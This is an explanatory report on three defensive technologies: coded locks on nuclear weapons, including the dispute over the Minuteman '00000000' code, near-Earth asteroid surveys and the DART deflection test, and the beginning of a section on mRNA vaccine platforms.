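By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with several NATO allies, on the understanding that Americans would keep control of them. Late that year members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. By one account, they found aircraft on runways in Germany and Turkey with working nuclear bombs on board and a German or Turkish pilot in the cockpit. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When they asked the sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

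President Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements were legal, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged individual might try to fire one. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records that by May 1, 1962, Kennedy had decided to resume sending them.

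Five weeks later Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The order rested on a memorandum by Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, which forms part of the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, each harder to achieve than the one before:

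- stopping a single deranged person;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle;
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from acting on their own. It could not reliably stop a captor who had time to work on the weapon. Stopping a captor would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and Wiesner recommended research on such a design.

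The cheapest of the five programs Wiesner described would have cost $2.9 million and covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the broadest, at about $23 million, which also covered American weapons in Europe and on aircraft carriers in European waters. It was due to be completed in August 1964. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program priority over almost everything else for resources.

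Wiesner also tried to answer the "always" side of the dilemma. He wrote that the locks were simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable. Commanders at any level could hold the codes, and in an emergency a president could release them to the American custodian in the field, which would make the weapons as ready as they had been before the locks. The protection therefore depended as much on who had the codes as on the locks themselves.

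### From combination locks to weapons that disable themselves

A PAL interrupts something the weapon needs in order to arm, and restores it only when it receives the right code. In January 1961 Los Alamos proposed putting a small coded switch in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon, with a cable to an outside connector where a crew could enter the code. For weapons that engineers could not quickly modify, Wiesner's program used mechanical combination locks as a stopgap. Some covered the socket for an arming plug, so nobody could insert the plug without the combination.

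Later locks had longer codes and more functions:

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | three to five digits | blocks access to a part or a circuit; no limit on guesses |
| Category A | four digits | electromechanical switch for missiles; crews plug in a portable device |
| Category B | four digits | for bombs; crews can enter the code from the cockpit; later versions limit the number of tries |
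| Category D | six digits | accepts several codes, so one message can unlock a chosen group of weapons |
| Category F | twelve digits | partly electronic; otherwise similar to Category D |

The limit on guesses matters more than the length of the code. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so someone who could make a guess every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours. If a six-digit lock allowed ten guesses before it shut down, a thief's chance of success would be 1 in 100,000.

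A thief with technical skill would try to get around the lock instead of guessing the code. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory decided that they could not make a lock indestructible and began work on a weapon that would stop functioning if anyone tampered with its lock. By 1964 they had shown that the approach could work, and engineers later built it into weapons with Category D and F locks. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables such a weapon until the factory rebuilds it.

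How well these locks work is secret, and published judgments differ. According to one American account from 1987, even a thief with the design drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not cause a detonation without the code. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, a paper on how smaller nuclear powers control their weapons, considers modern locks difficult but not impossible to bypass, and writes that specialists have always acknowledged that the locks only delay use. That delay is still useful if it gives soldiers time to recover the weapon.

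### Why accidents need different protection

Coded locks guard against people, while other devices protect against fires, crashes and faulty wiring. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, classes these other devices as safety features rather than control features. Environmental sensors, for instance, keep a warhead from arming until it has gone through the acceleration and free fall of a real flight. "Strong links" block electricity from reaching the detonation system unless they receive a signal that a fire or short circuit would be very unlikely to produce. "Weak links" are parts that fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the strong links give way.

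Coded locks don't prevent contamination when a weapon's conventional explosives go off in a crash, as happened in two accidents in the 1960s. In January 1966 an American bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off on impact, scattering plutonium over farmland. In 1968 another bomber crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland, and the explosives in all four of its bombs detonated. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. Elliott thinks that less sensitive explosives could have prevented most of the contamination.

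The United States aims to keep the chance of a nuclear detonation in a weapon accident below one in a million. Tests and analysis suggest that a single strong link fails in at most one in a thousand such accidents. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. This calculation holds only if one cause does not defeat both links, so designers pair links of different construction. No comparable figure exists for PALs, which have to withstand an adversary who can adapt.

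The two kinds of device can overlap. A strong link also hinders a thief, and some American weapons in the 2005 arsenal could destroy their own vital components as a control measure. But the signal that opens a strong link is usually not secret, which suggests that nobody relies on the link to keep thieves out.

### Slow adoption

The American military resisted PALs for years. Commanders eventually accepted the locks because they allowed more freedom to move weapons. Weapons kept together in a few storage sites are easy for an enemy to destroy or capture. With locks, commanders could spread them out early in a crisis while the codes stayed at a higher level. PALs therefore gave the military the flexibility it wanted as well as the safety that civilians wanted.

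Installation took much longer than Wiesner had planned. Some weapons had locks by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not, although even the cheapest version of the program included them. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey fought over Cyprus, the US secretary of defense learned that many of the short-range nuclear weapons in the region still had no PALs, and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of them. Finishing the installation took about two more years.

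In 1981, about half of American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks, the crudest kind, which had been introduced as a stopgap in 1962. Some of these locks were in use as late as 1987. The Navy mostly did without PALs at sea, where theft was unlikely and messages to submarines were unreliable. It relied instead on procedures that required many crew members to take part in a launch.

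### Was the launch code really 00000000?

The best-known story about these locks is that the code for America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for years. It comes from Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later campaigned against nuclear weapons. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, set the locks to zeros because it worried more about delays in wartime than about unauthorized launches. The crews' checklist included making sure the dials were still set to zeros. Robert McNamara, who had ordered the locks as secretary of defense, told Blair he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" to hear of it.

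The Air Force rejected the story. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military told the House Armed Services Committee that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair (2015) responded by citing Air Force documents. The 1973 Minuteman manual required crews to keep the eight dials at 00000000 "under normal conditions." Its launch checklist included turning the switch that enabled the missiles but not entering a code. The 1978 checklist added a step for entering an unlock code.

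The strongest evidence is the Strategic Air Command's official history of 1977, completed in 1978, long before the dispute. The command's historians wrote that it needed to remove the enable code from the underground launch centers to end their "independent launch capability." New panels would work only with a code that arrived with the launch order. So until 1977 crews could enable their missiles without any code from outside, which was Blair's main point.

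It is less clear whether the zeros were strictly "the code". According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to another panel. The equipment may therefore have held a stored code that it released when the dials stood at zero. If so, the Air Force's denial could be literally true and still misleading. Contrary to the popular version, the zeros only enabled the missiles, and the crew still had to turn their keys to launch them. The system was also part of the missile's launch controls, and Elliott notes that an eight-digit code does not fit any of the usual PAL categories.

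The 1977 change arose from a plan to save money and had little to do with Kennedy's worries. The Strategic Air Command wanted to employ fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, and it proposed letting one of the two officers on duty sleep. This weakened the rule that two people must watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons, so the command needed a technical substitute. Blair had been pressing the Air Force since 1974 to activate the locks as a barrier against terrorists, but the official history attributes the new panels to the sleeping arrangement. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the codes for enabling and launching a Minuteman III now come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command.

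Feaver calls the general problem the "paradox of control." The harder senior leaders try to restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find work-arounds, which the leaders may not know about. McNamara believed for about forty years that his locks had solved a problem, but the way the crews used them had left it in place.

### Sharing the locks with rivals

An unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed as many Americans as an authorized one, so the United States had an interest in good locks on Soviet weapons as well as its own. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when countries help rivals secure their nuclear weapons. He compared four cases and concluded that whether they help depends largely on how complex the technology is.

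A simple lock is easy to explain in words, but a complex one involves tacit knowledge, skill that engineers acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Weapons scientists from both countries have to work together for some time to pass on this knowledge, and each side risks revealing how its warheads work.

Between 1961 and 1963, when the locks were still basic, the United States shared the concept with the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers could build their own version from the idea, without using American parts or seeing an American weapon. It is uncertain how much they used the idea. According to one American account, the Soviet Union showed no interest when approached in 1971 and relied on "people watching people," but a former Soviet general implied that it had technical controls at some point.

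By the 1990s, PALs were far more complex and were closely tied to the rest of the warhead. Chinese specialists were interested in them, and American and Chinese weapons laboratories were in contact. The United States still withheld the technology, because sharing it might also have helped China with its warheads.

The same problem arose with Pakistan after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when American officials feared that extremists might get hold of its weapons. The United States provided training and security equipment but withheld its advanced locks. Pakistani officials were also wary of American locks, which might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. Reassuring them would be hard, because a recipient can't check a lock for hidden access without understanding its inner workings, which the supplier wants to keep secret.

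Russia was the exception among the later cases. From 1994 to 2007, American and Russian weapons scientists exchanged knowledge about warhead safety and security, including complex technologies. Repeated meetings between the laboratories gave the scientists time to build trust and share knowledge that was hard to convey in documents.

Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but so do others. Russia already had a large arsenal of advanced warheads, so American help could do little to improve it, whereas China and Pakistan had more to gain. Political relations also differed, and four cases are too few to separate these causes. The Soviet and Russian cases are the most informative comparison because the recipient stayed roughly the same while the locks became more complex. They suggest that complexity makes sharing slower and more demanding, but not impossible.

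RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which treats PALs as a precedent for cooperation on AI, similarly concludes that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. Such contact is now limited in nuclear security. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has derailed official US-China talks on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries met unofficially outside Beijing in July 2026.

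### Do locks encourage riskier deployment?

Feaver has also objected to giving locks to new nuclear states. A government that fears losing control of its weapons may keep them in pieces under guard. If locks make it feel secure, it may assemble the weapons and send them out to its troops. There are two examples of this kind of risk compensation in American history. Kennedy halted the dispersal of weapons to NATO allies and resumed it once locks were on the way, and the Strategic Air Command let officers sleep on duty once its new panels were in place.

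Suppose that the risk of unauthorized use is proportional to the number of weapons in the field, and that a lock stops 90 percent of attempts. A government could then field ten times as many weapons before the risk returned to its old level. If it did so and then sent out the codes in a crisis, the locks would no longer protect the weapons, and the risk would be ten times what it was before the locks were installed.

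That is a serious possibility, because the codes are meant to be sent out when war seems near. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, American safeguards focus on the period before a president authorizes nuclear use. The danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike, just when leaders most need to control escalation.

The reply to Feaver is that many governments would send their weapons out in a crisis anyway. Narang argues that every nuclear state eventually hands over the ability to fire, and that states differ mainly in when they do so. Pakistan probably keeps its weapons under tight central control in peacetime, with their components stored separately. It would have to assemble and disperse them early in a conflict with India, since it could not count on its communications surviving. Such a country might send unlocked weapons into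 the field if it had no locked ones.

This reply is strongest where weapons have already left storage, as in Europe in 1960. It is weaker for Pakistan, because a government that distrusts its communications has reason to send the codes with the weapons. A lock would then add protection only for the short time between dispersal and the release of the codes.

### What the locks have prevented, and who uses them

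There is no public record of a PAL stopping anyone from firing a nuclear weapon. Feaver only lists the locks among improvements that "may have helped forestall disaster." The absence of unauthorized explosions is weak evidence that PALs prevented any, because there were also none before 1962 and none from the submarines that sailed without PALs.

The case for the locks rests mostly on situations in which they would have mattered. Allied pilots sat in aircraft with usable American bombs, and in 1974 commanders in a conflict wanted American weapons that had no PALs. In both situations the only safeguards were guards and rules, and a coded lock would have added a technical barrier. PALs therefore probably lowered the chance of unauthorized use of American weapons in Europe. Nobody can say by how much, and an unauthorized explosion would not necessarily have led to a larger war.

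PALs do not protect against a reckless order from the president. Only the president can order American nuclear use (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*), and PALs enforce that rule on everyone below the president.

The United States has the best-documented locks. Elliott's list of the arsenal in about 2005 shows Category D or F locks on all the bombs and cruise missiles, but lists the type on ballistic missile warheads as unknown. According to Narang, Britain instead gives its Trident submarine crews everything they need on board to launch, so that they could retaliate even if an attack had destroyed the government. Russia appears to have coded controls, and Pakistani officials have said that Pakistan developed its own without foreign help. China seems to keep central control of its weapons until very late in a conflict, but public evidence does not establish whether it uses coded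 locks to do so. Nor does public evidence establish whether India, Israel or North Korea uses them.

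## Surveys of near-Earth asteroids

Near-Earth asteroids have orbits that cross or come close to Earth's. The impact of a large one could throw enough dust into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet and ruin harvests for years. Asteroid surveys are a defensive technology that uses telescopes to find these objects and computers to calculate whether any will hit Earth. The work resembles monitoring nuclear tests, except that an asteroid can't change its behavior to avoid detection. It also requires no treaty, and one country has paid for most of it.

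### From a moving dot to an orbit

A survey telescope takes several images of the same patch of sky in one night, usually some minutes apart. An asteroid shifts slightly against the stars from one image to the next. Astronomers used to record these images on photographic plates or film and compare them by eye. Spacewatch, a project at the University of Arizona, began routine detections with a digital detector in 1984. In 1990 it added software that picked out moving objects as the images came in, the first system of its kind, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). Digital detectors capture a much larger share of the incoming light than film does, so even a small telescope can find faint asteroids. In 2010 the most productive survey still employed an operator to spot faint objects that the software missed.

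Observatories send the positions they measure to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, the world's clearinghouse for such data. Its computers check whether each position belongs to a known object. If not, they estimate how likely the new object is to be a near-Earth one and post the promising cases online within minutes so that other observatories can look for them. An orbit has six unknowns, and each sighting supplies only two numbers, which give the asteroid's direction but not its distance. Astronomers therefore need at least three sightings to calculate an orbit, and one based on a few nights is still rough. In *DPS*, a report from an astronomy conference, Lakdawalla (2007) noted that amateurs did most of this follow-up work.

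Radar can't search large areas because its range is short, but it measures an asteroid's distance and speed directly. Don Yeomans of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) told the same conference that astronomers can predict an orbit over an average of 370 years with radar data, compared with 80 years without it. The most sensitive instrument for this work, the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, collapsed in 2020.

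A JPL program called Sentry projects each orbit about 100 years ahead to check for collisions, and a group at the University of Pisa runs a separate check. Because every orbit is uncertain, both programs test a range of possible orbits and calculate what share of them hit Earth. Suppose an asteroid could be anywhere along a line 1 million kilometers long on the date of a close approach, and Earth lies on this line. Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide, so if all positions are equally likely, the chance of an impact is about 1.3 percent. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometers and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 percent. Once the line no longer reaches Earth, the chance drops to zero. An asteroid that is going to miss can therefore look more and more dangerous until shortly before astronomers rule it out.

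### The warning about 2024 YR4

The asteroid 2024 YR4 followed this pattern. A telescope in Chile discovered it on December 27, 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. It was probably 40 to 90 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten civilization. In late January 2025, the estimated chance that it would hit Earth on December 22, 2032, passed 1 percent, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a formal notice. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on February 18, the highest it had recorded for an object of that size or larger. Within a week the estimate had fallen to a few thousandths of a percent.

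The asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which rates impact threats from 0 to 10. Only Apophis, discovered in 2004, had been rated higher, briefly reaching level 4 before further observations ruled out an impact. Steven Chesley of JPL predicted in 2007 that surveys for smaller asteroids would produce hundreds of warnings at level 1 and between 2 and 20 at level 4. He thought that "openness is the only reasonable approach," because a public warning gets more telescopes pointed at the object. Lakdawalla worried that frequent alarms might teach people to ignore astronomers.

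The case of 2024 YR4 is good evidence that the warning system can find a possible threat, publicize it and determine whether it is real within about two months. It gives little indication of what governments would have done if the chance of impact had kept rising.

### How one kilometer became the target

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction that was rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. The idea made scientists ask what an impact would do today. According to the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*, NASA held its first workshop on the subject in 1981. After an asteroid passed close to Earth in 1989,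 an American society of aerospace engineers urged Congress to act, and in 1990 Congress asked NASA for studies.

NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, published in 1992, estimated that finding nearly all the large asteroids would take more than a century at the existing rate of discovery. It proposed six telescopes with mirrors 2.5 meters wide, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The telescopes were meant to find more than 90 percent of the threatening asteroids over 1 kilometer wide within two decades.

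Research in the 1990s suggested that an asteroid of 1.5 to 2 kilometers could damage harvests worldwide, perhaps for several years. The true threshold was uncertain, so the experts set the limit at 1 kilometer to leave a safety margin.

Nobody built the six telescopes, but in 1998 Congress directed NASA to find at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects over 1 kilometer within ten years. NASA had spent about $1 million on the search the year before. Congress provided $1.6 million for the search in 1999 but dropped it from later budgets, so NASA funded it with money from other programs.

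The surveys made rapid progress anyway, partly by borrowing military technology. The LINEAR program used 1-meter telescopes and methods that the US Air Force had developed for tracking satellites. LINEAR made more than half of all near-Earth asteroid discoveries from 1998 to 2004. The search cost much less than the 1992 plan because the Air Force had already paid for the main tools.

It is hard to say when the surveys met the goal, because nobody knows the total number of asteroids. By October 2007 astronomers had found 788 objects over 1 kilometer, and many of them thought the goal was already met or soon would be. But 788 was only 72 percent of the 1,100 that a NASA team had estimated in 2003. The National Research Council put the share at perhaps 85 percent in 2010. In 2011 NASA announced that the search had passed 90 percent. Using data from an infrared space telescope, it estimated that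 there were 981 such objects, of which astronomers had found 911, or 93 percent. The same 911 would have been 83 percent of the older estimate of 1,100.

So part of the improvement came from a lower estimate of the total. Most telescopes measure an asteroid's brightness, and a small, shiny asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one. Astronomers had assumed that near-Earth asteroids reflect 11 percent of sunlight on average. Raising this to 14 percent reduced the estimated diameters by at least 10 percent, so some asteroids no longer counted as 1 kilometer wide. Infrared telescopes allow more accurate estimates of diameter because they measure the heat an asteroid gives off.

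### The missed 140-meter goal

In 2005 Congress set a second goal, to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects over 140 meters by 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region but not the whole world. Neither the administration nor Congress provided new money, and the National Research Council concluded in 2009 that the existing surveys could not meet the goal. By the deadline, surveys had found less than half of these objects.

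In November 2025 the number of known near-Earth asteroids reached 40,000. By then astronomers had found roughly 95 percent of the estimated number larger than 1 kilometer across, but a little under half of the estimated 25,000 larger than 140 meters.

Two new telescopes should speed up the search. The Rubin Observatory in Chile began its ten-year survey of the southern sky in June 2026. Its main purpose is general astronomy, but asteroids also appear in the images it takes, about a thousand a night. UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026) reports that tests lasting a month and a half revealed more than 11,000 new asteroids. Only 33 of them were near-Earth objects, because most asteroids orbit between Mars and Jupiter.

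NASA designed the other telescope, NEO Surveyor, specifically for this task. It will search in infrared light from a point 1.5 million kilometers from Earth, where it can detect asteroids that the Sun's glare hides from ground-based telescopes. The asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people came from the Sun's direction, and nobody detected it beforehand. The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* gives a launch date of September 2027, or June 2028 at the latest. The spacecraft's sunshade was ready in October 2026, according to NASA (2026). According to JPL's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor*, the telescope's first five years should bring the total found to at least two-thirds of the objects over 140 meters. NASA will therefore meet the 90 percent goal well over a decade late, if at all.

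### Lowering a risk by finding out

A survey replaces an average rate of impacts with knowledge of particular orbits, but it doesn't change any asteroid's path. Suppose asteroids over 1 kilometer across hit Earth once in 500,000 years on average. Without a survey, the chance of an impact in the next century is 100 ÷ 500,000, or 1 in 5,000. Now suppose astronomers catalogue 90 percent of these asteroids and find that none of them will hit Earth in that century. Only the remaining 10 percent could still hit, so the chance falls to a tenth of what it was, or 1 in 50,000.

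This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The estimate of the total is right. If the catalogue were only 80 percent complete, the rate would be one per 2.5 million years.
- The missing asteroids are no more likely to hit than the known ones. They may differ, since astronomers tend to miss asteroids that stay near the Sun in the sky or spend most of their time far from Earth.
- The predicted orbits are accurate for the whole period. Sentry looks about a century ahead. Over millions of years the planets' gravity changes the orbits, so the long-run average stays at one impact per 500,000 years.
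- Comets are left out. Comets on very long orbits give little warning, and no catalogue can cover them in advance.

The last assumption could greatly affect the result. The 1992 report attributed about 10 percent of impacts to long-period comets, but NASA's 2003 study put their share of the risk at about 1 percent. Adding comets at 1 percent of the original impact rate would change the result from one impact per 5 million years to about one per 4.5 million. Adding them at 10 percent would change it to one per 2.5 million, and comets would account for half of the remaining danger.

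Much of the tenfold drop in estimated risk came from learning that asteroids were not going to hit Earth, rather than from preventing impacts. Among 50,000 planets like Earth, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a large impact this century, about ten would be hit. If surveys found 90 percent of the asteroids near each planet, they would detect the incoming asteroid in about nine of those ten cases. They would find no threat to the other 49,991 planets, one of which would still be hit. The estimated risk for each of those planets would correctly fall to about 1 in 50,000, but all ten impacts would still happen if nobody could deflect an asteroid.

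The survey prevents impacts only if people can deflect the asteroids it finds. If deflection worked two times out of three, six of the nine warned planets would escape, and the number of impacts would fall from ten to four. If *p* is the original risk, *c* the share of asteroids in the catalogue and *d* the chance that a deflection succeeds, the average risk after a survey is *p*(1 − *cd*), which is still *p* when *c* = 0.9 and *d* = 0. Even without deflection, a warning could save lives by giving people time to store food or leave the area.

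None of the large asteroids found so far is expected to hit Earth this century. Knowing this is useful because governments can avoid spending heavily on stopping one. The surveys' contribution is also clearer than that of seismic monitoring or coded locks, because at the 1992 discovery rate the catalogue would still be far from complete, and no treaty or political change could have completed it.

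### What the 2003 study counted as a benefit

NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) assessed whether searching for smaller asteroids was worth the cost. The team estimated how many objects of each size exist, how often they hit Earth and how much damage they would do. It then simulated what various telescopes would find, allowing for weather and moonlight, and compared the telescopes' costs with the reduction in risk.

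The team measured risk in expected casualties per year, averaged over a very long time. For example, an impact that killed 100 million people once in a million years would count as 100 casualties a year, even though almost every year would have none. The team estimated that about 300 expected casualties a year would remain after the search for 1-kilometer asteroids ended in 2008. Finding 90 percent of the objects over 140 meters would reduce this to under 30. Systems that could find them within 20 years would cost between $236 million and $397 million.

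If the catalogue stayed useful for a century and every warning led to a successful response, it would prevent about 270 casualties a year, or 27,000 in total. Each casualty avoided would cost roughly $9,000 to $15,000, which is cheap compared with most safety rules in rich countries.

There are reasons to treat this bargain with caution. Tsunamis from ocean impacts made up 53 percent of the 300 casualties, and for smaller asteroids the study used tsunami "casualties" as a stand-in for property damage. Leaving tsunamis out would roughly double the cost per casualty. By 2009 the National Research Council considered the tsunami hazard too poorly understood to measure accurately enough. The study also counted the benefit as if somebody would act on every warning, though it acknowledged that a catalogue does not itself remove the hazard. In 2003 nobody had tried to deflect an asteroid. Finally,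 only 30 percent of the 300 casualties came from impacts large enough to disrupt the global climate. Most of the benefit of the 140-meter goal lies in preventing regional disasters, which usually fall short of a global catastrophe.

### Moving an asteroid

On September 26, 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 meters wide, at about 23,000 kilometers per hour. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, and neither threatened Earth. NASA chose a pair because astronomers could time the small asteroid's short orbit around the large one much more easily than they could detect a tiny change in a single asteroid's path around the Sun (BBC Sky at Night Magazine, *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted*, 2026).

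Before the crash, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. The crash shortened this by 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. Rock and dust flying off the surface gave the asteroid an extra push, much as exhaust pushes a rocket.

The change in speed was still only about 2.7 millimeters per second, so a deflection of this kind needs a long lead time. Changing the speed of an asteroid orbiting the Sun changes how long each orbit takes, and over time its position shifts by about three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed. Over 25 years, or 790 million seconds, the shift is 3 × 0.0027 m/s × 790 million s ≈ 6,400 kilometers. That is about the radius of Earth and could be enough to turn a hit into a miss.

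DART does not show that anyone could stop an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe. A 1-kilometer-wide asteroid of the same density as Dimorphos would have about 290 times its mass, so the same blow would change its velocity by only about 1/290 as much. Deflecting it would probably take many spacecraft or a nuclear explosive, and nobody has tested either method.

The European Space Agency sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to examine the damage. It arrived in November 2026 and stationed itself 25 to 30 kilometers away (ESA, *Hera spacecraft in ‘rectangular orbit’ around target asteroids*). Its images show that DART flattened an entire face of Dimorphos into a crater. The asteroid is now tumbling, and hundreds of boulders surround the pair. Scientists had disagreed about whether the crash had left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or done neither, which shows how uncertain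 their models were. Hera should release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the asteroid's interior (Greenwood, 2026, *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*). Engineers need such data because the extra push from flying debris depends on what an asteroid is made of, and the next target may be very different.

### Could someone aim an asteroid at Earth?

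In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it. This became known as the deflection dilemma. They argued that large natural impacts are so rare that even a small chance of misuse could outweigh the benefit of the ability to prevent them. They supported searching for asteroids but opposed building deflection systems before anyone had found an asteroid that needed deflecting.

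One reply is that making an asteroid hit Earth is harder than making one miss. A defender can push an asteroid off course in any convenient direction, while an attacker must find one that already passes very close and then steer it precisely at a small target. If an attacker can shift an asteroid's path by one Earth radius, and we ignore Earth's gravity, the original path must pass within two Earth radii of the planet's center. A circle of that radius has four times the area of Earth's disk, so suitable near misses are at most three times as common as impacts. For asteroids over 1 kilometer, that is at most about one every 170,000 years. But the reply gets weaker as the technology improves. If the attacker could shift the path by ten Earth radii, suitable asteroids could be up to 120 times as common as impacts, or about one every 4,200 years.

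Critics also point out that an asteroid makes a poor weapon. It might take decades to arrive, other countries could track it and push it back, and any state able to attempt this could build nuclear missiles that arrive in half an hour. These drawbacks make military use very unlikely, but they do less to rule out an attempt to destroy civilization or an accident while moving an asteroid for legitimate reasons.

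The surveys' success strengthens Sagan and Ostro's case. With 90 percent of the large asteroids catalogued and none on course to hit, a deflection system can remove at most the remaining risk of 1 in 50,000 per century. It would do more harm than good if the chance of someone misusing it to cause an equally bad impact were higher than that. Toby Ord makes a similar comparison in *The precipice*, and it is hard to be confident that any human risk is so small. The argument applies mainly to powerful systems kept ready for use, and much less to a spacecraft like DART, which could barely move a large asteroid. For the powerful systems, it seems reasonable to wait until a survey finds a target. Waiting carries its own risk, because a long-period comet might give only about a year's warning, which is probably too little time to design and launch a defense.

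## Vaccine platforms

A vaccine platform is a reusable method of making and delivering vaccines. For each new pathogen, developers insert a different antigen, the part of the pathogen that the immune system learns to recognize. They can prepare the parts of a vaccine that are the same for many viruses before anyone knows which virus will cause the next pandemic. This preparation matters because a new virus can spread around the world in weeks, whereas astronomers would usually have years of warning of a large asteroid.

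With older methods, developers had to grow each pathogen, find a way to weaken or kill it, and build a manufacturing process around it. This often took ten years or more.

### How an mRNA vaccine works

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions from a cell's genes to the machinery that makes proteins. An mRNA vaccine gives cells temporary instructions for making one protein of a virus. There are five steps:

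1. Scientists read the virus's genetic sequence and find the gene for a suitable surface protein. In coronaviruses this is the spike, which the virus uses to enter cells. A published sequence is enough, so developers don't need a sample of the virus.
2. They design the antigen. The spike changes shape as it fuses with a cell, and antibodies that fit only the later shape do little to prevent infection. Replacing two of the spike's building blocks with a stiffer one, proline, holds it in the earlier shape.
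3. An enzyme copies the gene into RNA in a vessel that contains no living cells. Manufacturers replace one of RNA's four chemical "letters" with a slightly modified version, because cells treat ordinary RNA from outside as a sign of infection and make less protein from it.
4. Manufacturers enclose the RNA in lipid nanoparticles, fatty particles about a ten-thousandth of a millimeter wide. These protect the RNA and help it enter cells.
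5. After the injection, cells make the spike protein for a short time and the RNA breaks down. The immune system responds with antibodies and with T cells, which kill infected cells. Some of these defenses persist and react faster to a real infection.

Only the sequence and the antigen are new for each virus. A factory that makes one mRNA vaccine can switch to another with few changes.

Viral-vector platforms deliver the antigen's gene inside a harmless virus. The University of Oxford's ChAdOx1 platform uses a chimpanzee cold virus that can't multiply in people. Manufacturers have to grow the vector in living cells, which is slower than making RNA, and people can become immune to the vector itself. But Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine could be stored in an ordinary refrigerator, while the Pfizer-BioNTech mRNA vaccine at first needed storage at about −70°C.

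### Decades of preparation

Scientists discovered mRNA in 1961, and a French team produced the first experimental mRNA vaccines in 1993, according to *How Did We Get Here*. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania showed that modifying RNA's building blocks could prevent the cell's immune reaction to it. The first drug to deliver RNA in lipid nanoparticles, a treatment for a rare nerve disease, was approved in 2018. *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2*, written in March 2020, noted that there was still no mRNA vaccine on the market.

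The antigen also came from earlier work. Scientists had learned to stabilize the spike while studying MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease first identified in 2012. Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna both used the same two stabilizing changes in their COVID-19 vaccines, according to the review *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*. Developers were partly lucky that the new virus was a coronavirus. If it had come from a family that nobody had studied closely, they might have needed months to find an antigen that worked.

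*Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compared BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. The two successful companies had spent years on the technology and had already run clinical trials against other diseases. Three companies are a small sample, but the finding fits the history, in which public funders supported much of the research before anyone could be sure it would produce a vaccine.

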